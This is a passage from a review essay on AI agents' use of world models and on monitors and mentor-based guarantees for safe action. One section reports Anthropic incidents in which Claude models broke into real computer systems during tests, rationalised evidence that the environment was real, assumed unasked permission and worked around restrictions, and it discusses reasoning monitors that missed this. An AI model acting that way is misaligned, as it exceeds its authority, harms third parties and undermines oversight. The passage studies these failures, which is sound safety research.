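In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) gave agents a separate world model and let them decide when to use it. They tested nine models that accept images, from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5, on four tasks involving games, navigation and a robot arm. The world model was an exact copy of the environment, so its predictions were always right.

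Even so, average success fell for six of the nine models when they had access to the copy. It rose by one or two percentage points for two models and stayed the same for one. Forcing the agents to simulate before every action made the results worse. Agents often simulated and replanned repeatedly without acting. How often they used the copy had little to do with how much it helped. GPT-5 consulted it in 21% of cases and improved slightly, while Llama 4 Maverick consulted it in nearly all cases and dropped eight points.

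In a second set of tests, the agents answered questions about pictures and could use a video generator to see a changed version of the scene. GPT-5 never used the generator, and the agents that did mostly used it to confirm an answer they already had. Suppose an agent is asked what stands behind a box and guesses a cup. If it requests a view from behind the box with a cup there, the generator will probably draw a cup. That picture is no evidence about the real scene, because the agent included its guess in the request.

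Qian and colleagues suggest that the agent should instead propose several answers, simulate each one, and choose the one that best matches the original picture. They haven't tested this. It should help when the right answer is among the proposals, and if none of them matches well, the agent has a reason to ask someone.

An agent may also need information that simulating an action can't easily provide. In *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents*, Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2026) give the example of a car about to change lanes without having checked its blind spot. Several simulated lane changes may go well, but the car should first find out whether the blind spot is empty. Kumar and colleagues therefore let agents query a belief, which is the probability of each possible current state given everything observed so far.

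In a text game about household chores, for instance, an agent might assign a probability of 1/8 to each of eight places where an egg could be. After three fruitless searches, each of the remaining five has a probability of 1/5. In three games, Kumar and colleagues combined such probabilities with a check on whether an action is allowed, which improved every agent they tried. A plain record of what the agent had already seen helped less.

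In one run, an agent using Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched the fridge, shelves and drawers for an egg that was in the garbage can, and it ran out of moves. When the agent could consult a belief, which listed possible locations and their probabilities, it found the egg, because Kumar and colleagues had built the list by hand from the game's rules for placing objects. An agent in a new environment has no such hand-built list. If its belief gives the true location a probability of zero, searching will never raise it. But searching will eventually rule out every location the agent thought possible, which is a clear sign that the belief was wrong.

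### Rules written as a program

Two of the harnesses in the ARC-AGI-3 study have the model write its rules as code. JevRSI, a newer system described in *Think Once, Act Fast* (Lai, Li and Liu, 2026), checks such code after every step. A small, fast model chooses the actions, and a larger language model writes supporting modules for it in the background, including a world model in Python.

1. Before each action, the program predicts the effects of the available actions. It can leave out any action it has no rule for.
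2. Each prediction must include something the system can check, such as whether anything visible will change, whether the episode will end, whether the reward will be positive, or which words will appear in the next description.
3. The small model reads the predictions and chooses.
4. The system compares the prediction for the chosen action with the result.
5. If they disagree, the larger model gets up to eight of the errors after the episode and rewrites the program.
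6. The system tests the new program on about 150 recorded steps, as well as those from the latest episode, before accepting it.

In a crafting game, for example, the program predicted that making one unit of C would use up two units of A and one of B, and the inventory then matched the prediction. In BabyAI, where an agent follows instructions in a grid world, one version of the system solved 64.0% of the tasks with the world model and 37.3% without it. The larger model also had to intervene less often as training went on. In BabyAI, its interventions fell from 126 in the first half to 75 in the second, counting all module types.

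The acceptance test is lenient. A first version of the program has to make checkable predictions for at least half the steps and get 60% of those predictions right. A revision may be up to two percentage points less accurate than the program it replaces. This standard may be good enough for a game, but a revision could pass while mispredicting the result of a rare and dangerous action.

The check also covers only the action the small model chose. If the program wrongly predicts that opening a door will fail, the small model will tend to avoid the door, and the error may never be detected. Because rewriting happens only after the episode ends, the correction helps only with later attempts. JevRSI never consults a person.

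### A monitor built from traces

A monitor can also be based on the agent's behaviour alone, without its beliefs. In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) build one from logs of past agent runs. They reduce each step to a type of activity, such as searching, editing or submitting, and count how often each type follows each other type. If there are 24 types, and a search followed 5 of 100 recorded edits, the estimated probability of a search after an edit is (5 + 1)/(100 + 24), or 4.8%. The added terms keep unseen steps from having a probability of zero. A run is unusual if it has many improbable steps.

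On SWE-agent, a system that repairs software, a classifier using this kind of information predicted failure from a complete run with an AUC of about 0.8. Cho and colleagues also tested a simpler rule that could stop a run early. It raises an alarm when the agent's cycle rate, which measures how much it repeats the same loop of activities, passes a threshold. The table compares two thresholds with a rule that flags every run. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct. The last column is calculated from the other figures and the failure rate of 84.3%.

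| Rule | Precision | Recall | Successful runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle rate above 0.750 | 86.4% | 85.2% | About 72% |
| Cycle rate above 0.957 | 100% | 11.3% | None |
| Flag every run | 84.3% | 100% | 100% |

Cho and colleagues recommend the lower threshold for alerting a person, but its precision looks good mainly because most runs fail. The same base-rate effect made other monitors look better in tests than in use. The lower threshold also flags almost three quarters of successful runs, so a person would learn little from the alarm. The higher threshold is more useful, since all of its alarms, about 38, were correct, which would be very unlikely by luck. But the test contained only about 60 successful runs, so the higher threshold could easily have produced no false alarms even if its actual false-alarm rate is a few per cent.

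The monitor predicts failure, which isn't the same as detecting that the agent's picture of the environment is wrong. An agent may understand a program and still be unable to fix it. More worryingly, the monitor may miss an agent whose picture is wrong. In 56% of the failed SWE-agent runs, the agent didn't get stuck in a long loop, and nearly all of these runs ended with the agent submitting a repair that didn't work. An agent with a confident but wrong picture of the bug would probably behave like this, and a threshold on loops is poorly suited to catching it. The rule also doesn't carry over to every kind of task. In a set of web-browsing tasks, the successful runs contained more loops than the failed ones.

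### Told that it was a simulation

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. The instructions described an exercise without internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected.

This mismatch is unusual because the models' predictions about their actions could be accurate. A step that works on a simulated computer may work equally well on a real one, so there is no prediction error to detect. The models were wrong about whom the action would affect. Claude Mythos 5 came close to writing this down when, at several points, it responded to signs of the real internet by noting that its next step would work either way.

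Mythos 5 repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it wasn't. Anthropic showed each piece of evidence separately to copies of the model that hadn't seen the rest of the run, and they were much more likely to conclude that the system was real. Anthropic calls the original model's reasoning biased, meaning that it interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. The result suggests that a monitor could show each new observation to a copy of the model that isn't working on the task.

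Anthropic reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with stronger hints that the environment was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much the same, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. So its wrong picture of the environment was only part of the problem. The model was also willing to continue even when that could do harm, which Anthropic calls recklessness.

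The other models made different mistakes. An internal research model tested at length whether the internet was real and decided that it was a complete replica. It stopped as soon as it realised its mistake, but when Anthropic reran the incident, the model carried on in most of the runs, so the stop may have been luck. Claude Opus 4.7 correctly recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise permitted the attack, which it could easily have checked by asking a person. It attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

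It is hard to know what a model believed in such a case. Anthropic first reported that the models had mistaken the real systems for part of the exercise, then withdrew that explanation because it relied on the models' own statements. The same difficulty affects monitors. New monitors that Anthropic tested, which read a model's reasoning after a run, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led them to classify everything as simulated. Monitors that block actions during a run reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

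Newer models do better but still make the error. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating that the environment was simulated. They were right, so this test can't show what they would do on a real system.

### Do agents stop and ask?

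No person was involved between the model's actions in any of the four incidents. Some of the models tried to end the task, and an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it found no way to abort. A model that detects a problem needs a way to report it. Another Anthropic report, in October 2026, described more unintended actions. In most of those cases, the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

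Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a safeguard that doesn't depend on the model's judgement. A classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person, without the agent asking for advice.

None of these studies measures how often deployed agents stop to ask a person, or whether they choose the right moments. The closest evidence is Lai and colleagues' test of JevAgentHarness, in which a small model hands a decision to a larger model, rather than a person, whenever its confidence is below 0.8. On household tasks in unfamiliar rooms, the small model succeeded 46% of the time alone and 81% of the time with the larger model's help. An agent run by the larger model succeeded 83% of the time.

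In the crafting game, with longer recipes than in training, each model succeeded about 62% of the time alone, but the pair succeeded only 4% of the time. Lai and colleagues suggest that asking for help when confidence was low didn't stop the small model from making harmful decisions. That can't be the whole explanation, because the small model did far better when it made every decision itself. Perhaps each model disrupted plans that the other had begun, or this rival system was set up badly. Comparing it with a version that handed over equally often, but at random, would help show whether the timing of the requests was to blame.

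## What can be proved about an agent that asks for help?

Unlike an experiment, a mathematical proof can cover every environment that meets its assumptions, including ones nobody has tried. Theorists call the adviser a mentor. Their main results show that asking a mentor for help can make an agent almost as safe as the mentor, provided that the mentor's choices follow a learnable pattern and that advice carries over to similar situations.

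### A product of chances

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study an agent that takes T steps. At each step it observes its situation x and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff μ(x, y) of an action y is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet. A catastrophe is any irreparable harm, such as a crash or a serious medical error. The agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe over all T steps is the product of its payoffs.

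The chance that an agent stays safe for a whole run is the product of its chances at each step, so small risks compound. If each step is 99.9% safe, the chance of getting through 1,000 steps is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, and for 10,000 steps it is about 0.005%. To be 99% safe over 1,000 steps, the agent needs to be about 99.999% safe at each one. Most learning theory only requires the average loss per step to shrink, which is too weak a guarantee if one loss ends the run.

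The regret is the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's. If the mentor would avoid catastrophe 98% of the time and the agent 95%, the regret is 0.03. The agent never observes the payoffs, because it sees only whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was. It learns solely from the mentor's answers. The aim is for both the regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks a question to approach zero as T grows.

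For an answer to be useful more than once, it has to apply to other situations. Plaut and colleagues call this local generalization and define it by

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖,

where m(x) is the mentor's action in situation x and L is a constant. In words, if the agent in situation x copies what the mentor did in x′, its safety differs from the mentor's by at most L times the distance between the two situations.

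### Why a few questions are not enough in general

Plaut and colleagues prove that, even with local generalization, an agent's worst-case regret approaches 1 if the rate at which it asks for help approaches zero. So in some environments, the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe even though the mentor is perfectly safe.

The proof uses an environment much like this one. At each step, a cart appears at a random point in a corridor of length 1 and must keep left or right. The corridor is divided into f equal stretches. In each stretch, one side, chosen by a coin toss, is completely safe. The other side is safe at the ends of the stretch, but its risk rises to L/(2f) in the middle. The risk changes gradually, so local generalization holds, but an answer about one stretch gives no information about the next.

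Let L be 1, and suppose the cart takes a million steps, asks 100 questions and faces 10,000 stretches. It asks no questions in at least 99% of the stretches, and there it picks the wrong side about half the time, or on roughly 495,000 steps. Each wrong choice carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000, so the chance of surviving all of them is e^(−495,000/40,000), about 1 in 240,000.

The number of stretches has to suit the number of questions. With 100 stretches, the cart could ask once in each. With a million, the wrong side would be so nearly safe that the cart could always choose it and survive at least 61% of the time. The proof sets the number of stretches to roughly the square root of the product of questions and steps, which is 10,000 here. If the cart asked 10,000 questions, the corridor would have 100,000 stretches and the cart would survive about 32% of the time. That is still bad,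 but it shows that "almost certain" describes very long runs.

### When the mentor's choices follow a pattern

The corridor is hopeless because the safe sides follow no pattern, but advice usually follows a rule, such as braking early if the floor is wetter than some threshold. For their positive theorem, Plaut and colleagues assume that the agent starts with a set of candidate policies that includes the mentor's policy and is simple by one of two standard measures.

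The VC dimension is the largest number of situations for which the set contains a policy for every possible way of assigning one of two actions to each situation. It is 1 for rules with a single wetness threshold, because any one floor can get either action, but no such rule brakes early on a damp floor and late on a soaked one. The theorem needs only a finite VC dimension if the situations arise with some randomness. If an opponent may choose each situation exactly, the theorem needs a finite Littlestone dimension, which is the number of mistakes the opponent can force on the best possible learner.

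The agent then works as follows:

1. It gives each candidate policy a weight and draws one at random, favouring high weights. That policy proposes an action.
2. It measures the distance from the present situation to the nearest stored one where the mentor took the same action. If the distance is above a threshold, it asks the mentor and stores the answer.
3. Otherwise it takes the proposed action.
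4. On a small, random share of steps it asks anyway, and lowers the weight of the policies that disagree with the answer.

The check in step 2 covers the situation and the action together, so a hundred answers of "brake early" in nearby situations do not support braking late.

The weights limit how often the agent departs from the mentor's choice, and the distance check limits the loss from each departure. The table shows how the two combine when one number describes the situation and L is 1. It leaves out constants and logarithms, so only the trend is reliable.

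| Steps | Questions | Departures from the mentor | Highest cost of each | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 100,000 (10%) | 100 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| 1 trillion | 10 billion (1%) | 10,000 | 0.00000001 | 0.0001 |

In a longer run, the agent asks more questions and makes more mistakes in total, but it asks less often and its mistakes are less harmful. Regret is lower for a longer run because the agent knows the length in advance and sets a stricter distance threshold. Regret doesn't fall over the course of a single run.

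Most of the questions in the table are the random ones from step 4. In the million-step run, unfamiliar situations account for at most about 10,000 of the 100,000 questions. Unlike the random requests in CoinRun, the random questions here teach the agent the mentor's policy.

### When actions change later situations

In that model, the regret compares the agent and the mentor in the same series of situations. But an action can determine which situations come next. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) give the example of a choice between two untried actions. One leads permanently to "Heaven", where every reward is high, and the other to "Hell", where every reward is low. An agent without help can only guess. If it ends up in Hell, its regret would stop growing when measured in its own situations, because the mentor could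 do no better there.

The 2025 paper compares separate runs by the mentor and the agent from the same starting point, and defines regret as the difference in total reward. If the mentor reaches Heaven and the agent reaches Hell, regret grows by almost the maximum reward at every later step.

The proof shows that the agent described above, with adjusted settings, already does well by this stricter standard. It splits the regret into two parts, using what the mentor would earn in the situations the agent reached. One part is the loss from reaching worse situations than the mentor would, and the other is the loss from choosing worse actions than the mentor would in the situations the agent reached. Local generalization now applies to the probabilities of the next state, so copying the mentor's action from a similar state leads to nearly the same future. If R bounds the agent's total regret in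 the catastrophe model, the agent loses at most (T + 1)R in reward. With R = 0.01 and T = 1,000 steps, that is about 10 out of a possible 1,000.

This step works because the agent never uses the payoffs. Its behaviour satisfies the catastrophe bound for every permitted payoff function at once, so we can choose one afterwards in the proof that represents the chance of reaching the wrong states.

The theorem then guarantees that the average reward lost per step approaches zero, as does the share of steps with a question. Earlier guarantees of this kind required a finite number of states, so that the agent could eventually ask about each one. But the bounds on lost reward and questions per step shrink very slowly when many numbers describe a state. With n numbers, the bounds on the totals grow as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) over T steps. If n is 10, the bound on the share of steps with a question falls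 as T^(−1/22), so it reaches 10% after about 10²² steps, again ignoring constants. At ten steps a second, that would take about 2,000 times the age of the universe. A real agent might need far less help, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that.

Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. They expect that starting with recorded data, rather than none, could greatly reduce the number of questions it asks.

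### A learner that may answer "I don't know"

An older approach forbids wrong answers instead of limiting the harm they do. Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, define a learner that must either answer each question accurately or say "I don't know", in which case it then finds out the answer. A single inaccurate answer makes the whole run a failure, and the chance of failure must stay below a chosen limit. The number of times the learner says "I don't know" must also have a limit.

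One example is a bar where one regular starts fights and another prevents them. A fight breaks out whenever the troublemaker is there without the peacemaker. The learner doesn't know who these two are, and has to predict from the guest list whether there will be a fight. With ten regulars, there are 90 possible pairs of troublemaker and peacemaker. The learner keeps every pair that fits the evidence, and if they all predict the same outcome for tonight's guests, it gives that answer. If they disagree, it says "I don't know", sees what happens and rules out at least one pair. It can therefore say "I don't know" at most 89 times, although there are 1,024 possible groups of guests.

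The same method can tell a planner which parts of its simulator to trust. Under the standard bound, a learner needs 738 observations to estimate the probability that a cart slips in a given aisle to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence. Until then it outputs "I don't know". Li and colleagues mainly wanted to help agents explore, so their planner treats an unknown route as a good one and tries it. A cautious agent would instead ask a person when the learner outputs "I don't know".

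An agent that must never be wrong may have to say "I don't know" very often. Suppose a floor is safe only if every condition on a hidden list holds, and the list is drawn from 40 candidates. A learner that guesses "unsafe" whenever it is uncertain makes at most 41 mistakes, but one that is not allowed to guess could have to say "I don't know" on the order of a million times.

The guarantee also requires the truth to be among the learner's hypotheses. If the bar has two troublemakers, all the remaining pairs may agree on a wrong prediction. The learner discovers the problem only if it rules out every pair, which might never happen because it stops asking once the pairs agree. Li and colleagues list this case as an open problem.

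### A planner that assumes the worst

The earlier agents in this section either imitate a mentor or learn to predict. The agent in Cohen and Hutter (2020), *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, is closer to the safeguard in the warehouse because it plans with simulators. It has an infinite list of possible world models and gives each a probability based on the evidence. It takes the most probable models until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β, say 95%. It then rates each plan by the lowest reward that any of these models predicts, and picks the plan with the highest rating.

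The agent decides whether to defer to the mentor by sampling one world model and one mentor model according to their probabilities. It defers if the sampled mentor would earn more in the sampled world than the agent's own worst-case value plus a random margin, or if the agent's best worst-case value is zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much as the mentor and that its probability of deferring approaches zero.

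The safety theorem covers any event that has never happened, provided a program can recognise it from the agent's observations and actions within certain limits on computing time and memory. For any such event, if β is close enough to 1, the agent will probably never be the first to cause it. Nobody has to name the event in advance or label it as bad.

The proof uses a second world that is identical to the real one until the event happens, after which every reward is zero. Because the event hasn't happened, no evidence can distinguish the two worlds, and the ratio of their probabilities stays fixed. Suppose the agent gives the second world a probability of 2%. With β at 95%, the probabilities of the other models it considers may add up to enough, so the agent can ignore the second world. With β at 99%, the other models add up to only 98%, so the agent has to include it. Any plan that causes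 the event is then worth nothing in the worst case. The agent chooses another plan or, if all of them are worthless, defers.

This approach avoids good surprises as well as bad ones. It also requires the real world to be on the agent's list, and if the list is long enough to make that plausible, nobody can carry out the calculation. The results hold only in the limit, with no bound on how long the agent takes to match the mentor.

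*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) simplifies the design and adds convergence rates. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes that a reward of −L is possible. After a long run of good rewards, it therefore expects that trying something new could lose far more than it could gain. It defers to a mentor when its predicted value drops to −1 or below, and also at random times that become rarer. Over T steps, its total shortfall against the best of several mentors grows only slightly faster than T^(2/3), so its average shortfall per step approaches zero.

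If L is large enough, the agent's own planning never causes a given event before a mentor does. The L required doubles with each extra bit in the shortest program that recognises the event. The bound on how often low predicted values make the agent defer grows in proportion to L, so protection against more complicated events may require many more interruptions. The agent is also impossible to compute exactly. Ebtekar and Cohen warn that it might build a successor without the safeguard, which a mentor could be unable to stop.

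### Can a person be the mentor?

All the guarantees against catastrophe depend on the mentor's safety. If the mentor is 99.9% safe at each step, an agent with zero regret has a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps without a catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues (2024) think high-stakes uses should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and suggest that where none exists it may be better not to use the agent. In Ebtekar and Cohen's design, protection against an event ends once mentors have caused it often enough.

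A wrong answer can also affect later decisions. The catastrophe model assumes that the mentor follows one fixed policy, so the agent stores each answer and relies on it in similar situations. If the adviser in Austin had been this agent's mentor, the mistaken "No" could have led it to drive past other buses. Real advisers also disagree, and their combined answers may not match any candidate policy.

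In the models with a mentor, help arrives before the situation changes. The bounds also apply to the number of questions over the whole run and don't limit how many come at once. A fleet could ask for help on 1% of its steps over a year and still send most of its questions during one power cut, when its advisers couldn't keep up.

Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, doubt that every deployed system can have its own human supervisor, and study an agent that can only act or abstain. Abstaining is always safe and earns nothing. Acting earns at most 1 but can lose any amount, and the loss can grow with the distance from familiar situations. They prove that an agent can have an infinite expected loss if it always acts on its first step, however strange the situation. A cautious agent can learn where acting is worthwhile if the situations come from a fixed distribution. But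 if every situation is far from familiar ones, no agent can safely learn which actions are good, and the best choice is to abstain every time. The cart could do that by staying parked, but not every machine can stop safely.

### Does similar mean equally dangerous?

Local generalization requires nearby situations to have similar risks under the same action. On the wet floor, a cart moving at 2 m/s stops in time if it brakes 0.69 m before the rack but not if it brakes at 0.67 m, so two almost identical situations can have opposite outcomes. If similarity is measured by distance to the rack, no reasonable value of L satisfies this requirement.

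Plaut and colleagues (2025) discuss a similar case, in which the risk of cancer jumps once a spot on an X-ray exceeds 3 mm. They reply that a better description would place a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot far apart. The agent doesn't need to know that description, but it needs accurate distances based on it. They compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has.

The 2024 paper proves that this assumption is necessary. Without it, an agent that rarely asks for help fails even if the mentor follows a very simple rule, such as "take action 1 only within this interval". If the interval is small, the agent will probably never ask about a situation inside it, and a single wrong action there may be fatal.

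A large L also weakens the guarantee, because the regret bound is proportional to L. In the million-step example, an L of 1,000 would raise the bound from 0.01 to 10. Regret is a difference between two probabilities and can't exceed 1, so a bound of 10 gives no information. The run would need about 10¹⁵ steps to bring the bound back to 0.01.

The 2025 proof assumes that the agent observes the full state. If neither the cart nor the mentor can detect the water, the mentor will advise braking at the usual point, and the cart will follow the advice and hit the rack with zero regret. If only the mentor can see the water, its advice for the same cart observation will depend on whether the floor is wet. The mentor then has no fixed policy that the cart could learn from its own observations, so the theorem no longer applies.

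## Why can a wrong simulator raise no alarm?

Suppose the warehouse cart always brakes gently, at 1 m/s², so it stops from 2 m/s in 2 m. It can do this on a dry floor, which allows braking at up to 5.9 m/s², or a wet one, which allows up to 2.9 m/s². If the floor is wet but the simulator still assumes it is dry, the simulator still correctly predicts 2 m. The residual is zero at every stop, so even CUSUM accumulates no error. Then a person steps out half a metre ahead. The planner could steer around them, but it brakes hard because the simulator predicts that the cart will stop in 0.34 m. On the wet floor the cart needs 0.68 m, so it hits the person.

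This is a silent mismatch, meaning one that doesn't set off the monitor in use. The monitor was working, but until the emergency the cart's own actions had produced no evidence of the water.

### What gentle driving can't reveal

In the simulator, the cart slows at the commanded rate or at μg, whichever is lower. For a command of 1 m/s², every friction coefficient above about 0.10 gives the same stop. A simulator with μ = 0.6 and one with μ = 0.3 therefore fit a record of gentle stops equally well. An engineer who starts out thinking a dry floor is nine times as likely as a wet one has no reason to change those odds after a million such stops. In general, data from an agent's usual actions can't distinguish between two simulators that make the same predictions for those actions, however much their predictions differ for others.

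Engineers who estimate road friction have the same problem. Ojala (2026), in *Mapping Tire-Road Friction Coefficients Along Driven Trajectories*, explains that friction is only weakly observable until a tyre reaches its peak force. Some methods try to infer grip from the small amount that real tyres slip in gentle braking, which varies with the surface, but the measurement is noisy and doesn't always track friction. *Online Slip Detection and Friction Coefficient Estimation for Autonomous Racing* (2025) uses the highest traction observed so far without slip as its estimate. That should work well for a racing car, which often drives near its limit, but for the gentle cart it would show only that μ is at least 0.10.

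Game theorists call a stable form of this situation a self-confirming equilibrium. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) explains that a player's beliefs must match what the player observes after the actions they actually take, but can be wrong about everything else. If the simulator's friction value were too low, the planner would avoid hard braking, so no stop would ever show that the floor had more grip than predicted. That error could last for years, but it would only make the cart slower. A friction value that is too high could last just as long if the cart never needed to brake hard, and then cause a collision the first time it did.

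In a Berk–Nash equilibrium, a related concept, the player's beliefs are the best fit its model allows, even if that fit is poor. A monitor could then measure a lasting residual, but more learning wouldn't remove it. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) applies this to an AI agent that chooses between honest and sycophantic answers. An agent with a correct model settles on whichever kind is rewarded more often, but one whose model is wrong in the way the paper describes can settle on either.

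### Models with the same blind spot

Disagreement among several models is a useful warning only if they make different mistakes. Suppose the cart's log contains many hard stops, all on dry floors, and developers train five models on it. On a wet floor that looks dry, the models might predict 0.33, 0.34, 0.34, 0.34 and 0.35 m. Their predictions differ by at most 2 cm, but each is wrong by about 34 cm.

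*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) considers models that grade answers and splits the error of model j into c + uⱼ, where c is shared by all the models and uⱼ is specific to model j. Disagreement measures how far each model's score is from the average, and subtracting the average cancels c. The models can therefore share a large error and still disagree very little. The paper concludes that the scores alone can't reveal such an error. Finding it takes an external reference or further assumptions about how the errors arise.

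Shared errors can be common. *Harnessing Disagreement* (2026) tested a triage system with two agents on 82,332 cases. Each agent was wrong about 19% to 20% of the time. Both were wrong in 13.4% of cases, compared with the 3.8% expected if their errors had been independent. The agents agreed in 57% of the cases that the system got wrong, and in 91% of those where it dangerously underestimated the severity. The last figure is probably so high because the system makes a cautious choice when the agents disagree, which prevents most underestimates in those cases and leaves mainly those where the agents agree, which disagreement can't reveal.

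### New scenes with familiar descriptions

A world model's encoder can remove evidence of a mismatch before it reaches the monitor. In perceptual hallucination, for example, the encoder turns an unfamiliar maze into one from the training data. Hansen and Wang note that the model then predicts from the false scene as if it were real. If the encoder gives a wet floor and a dry floor the same latent state z, any score the monitor computes from z alone is the same for both.

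Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, show how this happens in an image classifier. They trained a network to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart, then tested whether its internal features could be used to detect pictures of dogs. The AUC was 0.537, barely better than guessing. Training hadn't required the network to tell dogs from cats, so its features for the two largely overlapped. The same problem may explain why the CoinRun agent stayed confident as it ran past the coin, and why the KL bound did no better than chance on a robot with altered joint damping.

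Larger networks reduce the problem slowly. Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on both familiar and unfamiliar images, which a real monitor wouldn't have, to find the best result any detector could get from a network's features. On a hard test set, the classifier still had an error of more than 5% when it used features from a very large network trained on internet-scale data. Practical detectors did much worse. When the threshold let 95% of familiar images through, scores based on the network's uncertainty missed more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average across 14 networks.

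### Slow changes that become the new normal

A monitor needs regular recalibration, which can hide a slow drift. Suppose the cart's tyres lose 1% of their grip each week, and every Monday an engineer resets the monitor so that last week's average error counts as zero. A hard stop gets at most 7 mm longer each week, or 0.14 standard deviations, so the monitor raises no alarm. After 69 weeks the cart needs 0.68 m to stop, as it would with new tyres on a wet floor.

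The mistake is to recalibrate the monitor but not the simulator. If the engineer had also lowered μ each week, the predictions would have stayed right and the planner would have braked earlier. Keeping the first week's average as the CUSUM's zero would also have helped. If the cart made enough hard stops, the CUSUM could then have detected the drift around the ninth week, well before the fast plan would fail in about the 38th.

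Retraining a learned simulator on data from its own operation raises the same concern because errors can persist through updates, as Wang and colleagues warn.

### Right about what it measures

The gentle-braking error eventually shows up in the residual, when the cart slides, but some errors never do. Suppose the cart carries a tall stack of boxes, and the simulator predicts only the cart's position and speed. It could predict a hard stop to the millimetre while the boxes fall off. Since no sensor measures the boxes, the residual would stay at zero throughout.

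According to Wang and colleagues, a wrong simulator can raise no alarm because a state can be sufficient for the task without being sufficient for safety. Two histories can lead to the same predicted reward but differ in a fact that determines which action is safe. The risk is greatest with world models that learn only what they need to predict rewards, such as MuZero, because nothing in their training favors keeping other facts. The Claude models that attacked real computers had a similar gap, since they were wrong about who owned those computers.

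Checking that the machine is within its intended operating conditions may not help either. Hodge and colleagues distinguish situations outside those conditions from gaps inside them. For a car built for Europe, a Chinese road sign is outside the conditions, while a rare European sign is inside them. The car's model may not have learned the rare sign, either because the training data had too few examples or because of how the developers trained it. The Waymo cars that entered construction zones in May 2026 may have had such a gap.

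### Commands with the wrong meaning

*Detecting Silent Action-Interface Mismatch with Calibrated Relational World Models* (Zhu, Li and Tang, 2026) provides the most direct test of silent mismatches, focusing on the connection between a planner and a robot's motors. Each command to the robot arm has seven numbers: three for movement, three for rotation and one for the gripper. If the planner and the controller follow different conventions, a command can have the right format and stay within the permitted range but mean different things to the two.

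Zhu and colleagues used recordings of simulated robot tasks from LIBERO, a public benchmark. Their main test had 432 recorded runs of ten tasks. They altered the commands in five ways:

- halving every movement and rotation;
- swapping the X and Y axes;
- reversing the X axis;
- dividing rotations by 57.3, the ratio between degrees and radians;
- reversing the gripper, so that "open" means "close".

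They kept only the altered commands that stayed within the normal range, so a range check would have passed all of them. The monitor learns from unaltered recordings how a state s, an action a and the resulting change in the state Δs normally go together. The study compares three scores. One is the residual of a linear model that predicts Δs from s and a. The joint score fits four overlapping bell curves to s, a and Δs together, and is high when the combination is improbable. The conditional score uses the same curves but measures only how improbable Δs is, given s and a:

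score = −log p(s, a, Δs) + log p(s, a).

| Score | Recall at a 2.5% false alarm rate | Fault correctly identified |
|---|---|---|
| Linear residual | 46.1% | 92.7% |
| Joint | 61.0% | 95.8% |
| Conditional | 65.7% | 94.6% |

The conditional score probably does best because the joint score also rises when a command is rare but correct, which forces the threshold up. To identify a fault, the system undoes each known fault in turn and picks the correction that makes the record look most normal. It could then ask a technician a useful question, such as whether someone has swapped the X and Y axes.

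Zhu and colleagues matched the false alarm rates after the test to make the comparison fair. With thresholds chosen beforehand, false alarm rates were 2.6% to 3.2%, and recall hardly changed.

The monitor failed on small errors. When a constant 0.05 was added to each X command, recall was about 3%, almost the same as the false alarm rate. Delays of one or two frames were also hard to detect. The method did badly on recordings from other robots. Recall was 2% to 9% for the three faults tested on DROID, a varied collection of real robot recordings, and 11% to 12% on the three tasks of another collection, HYDRA. It reached 60% on a third robot, but that test had only one task.

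Even the 65.7% may be too optimistic, because the test pairs each altered command with the movement the original command had caused. When Zhu and colleagues instead estimated how the robot would have responded to the altered command, the joint score's median recall on LIBERO fell from 64% to 24%. The system also handles faults missing from its list poorly. With the reversed X axis left off, it recognised only 37% of reversals as an unknown fault, and it usually ranked swapped axes as the most likely fault.

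### What silence is worth

Suppose 1% of robots have one of the five faults. With the conditional score, a single alarm raises the probability of a fault from 1% to 21%, which is a good reason to inspect the robot. A step without an alarm lowers it from 1% to about 0.35%. If the possible fault is a small offset, a step without an alarm lowers the probability only to 0.99%.

Observing more steps helps rule out some faults. Over 100 affected steps, a fault with 66% recall would set off about 66 alarms, compared with two or three in normal operation, so a long run without alarms is good evidence against it. A small offset would set off three or four, and distinguishing that from normal would take thousands of steps. For an untested fault, the recall is unknown, so we can't calculate how strongly a lack of alarms counts against it.

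Zhu and colleagues therefore recommend treating an alarm as a possible reason to request an inspection, but not treating the absence of an alarm as proof that the interface is correct. They also advise against letting the system correct commands automatically, since its best explanation can be wrong.

### What no detector can do

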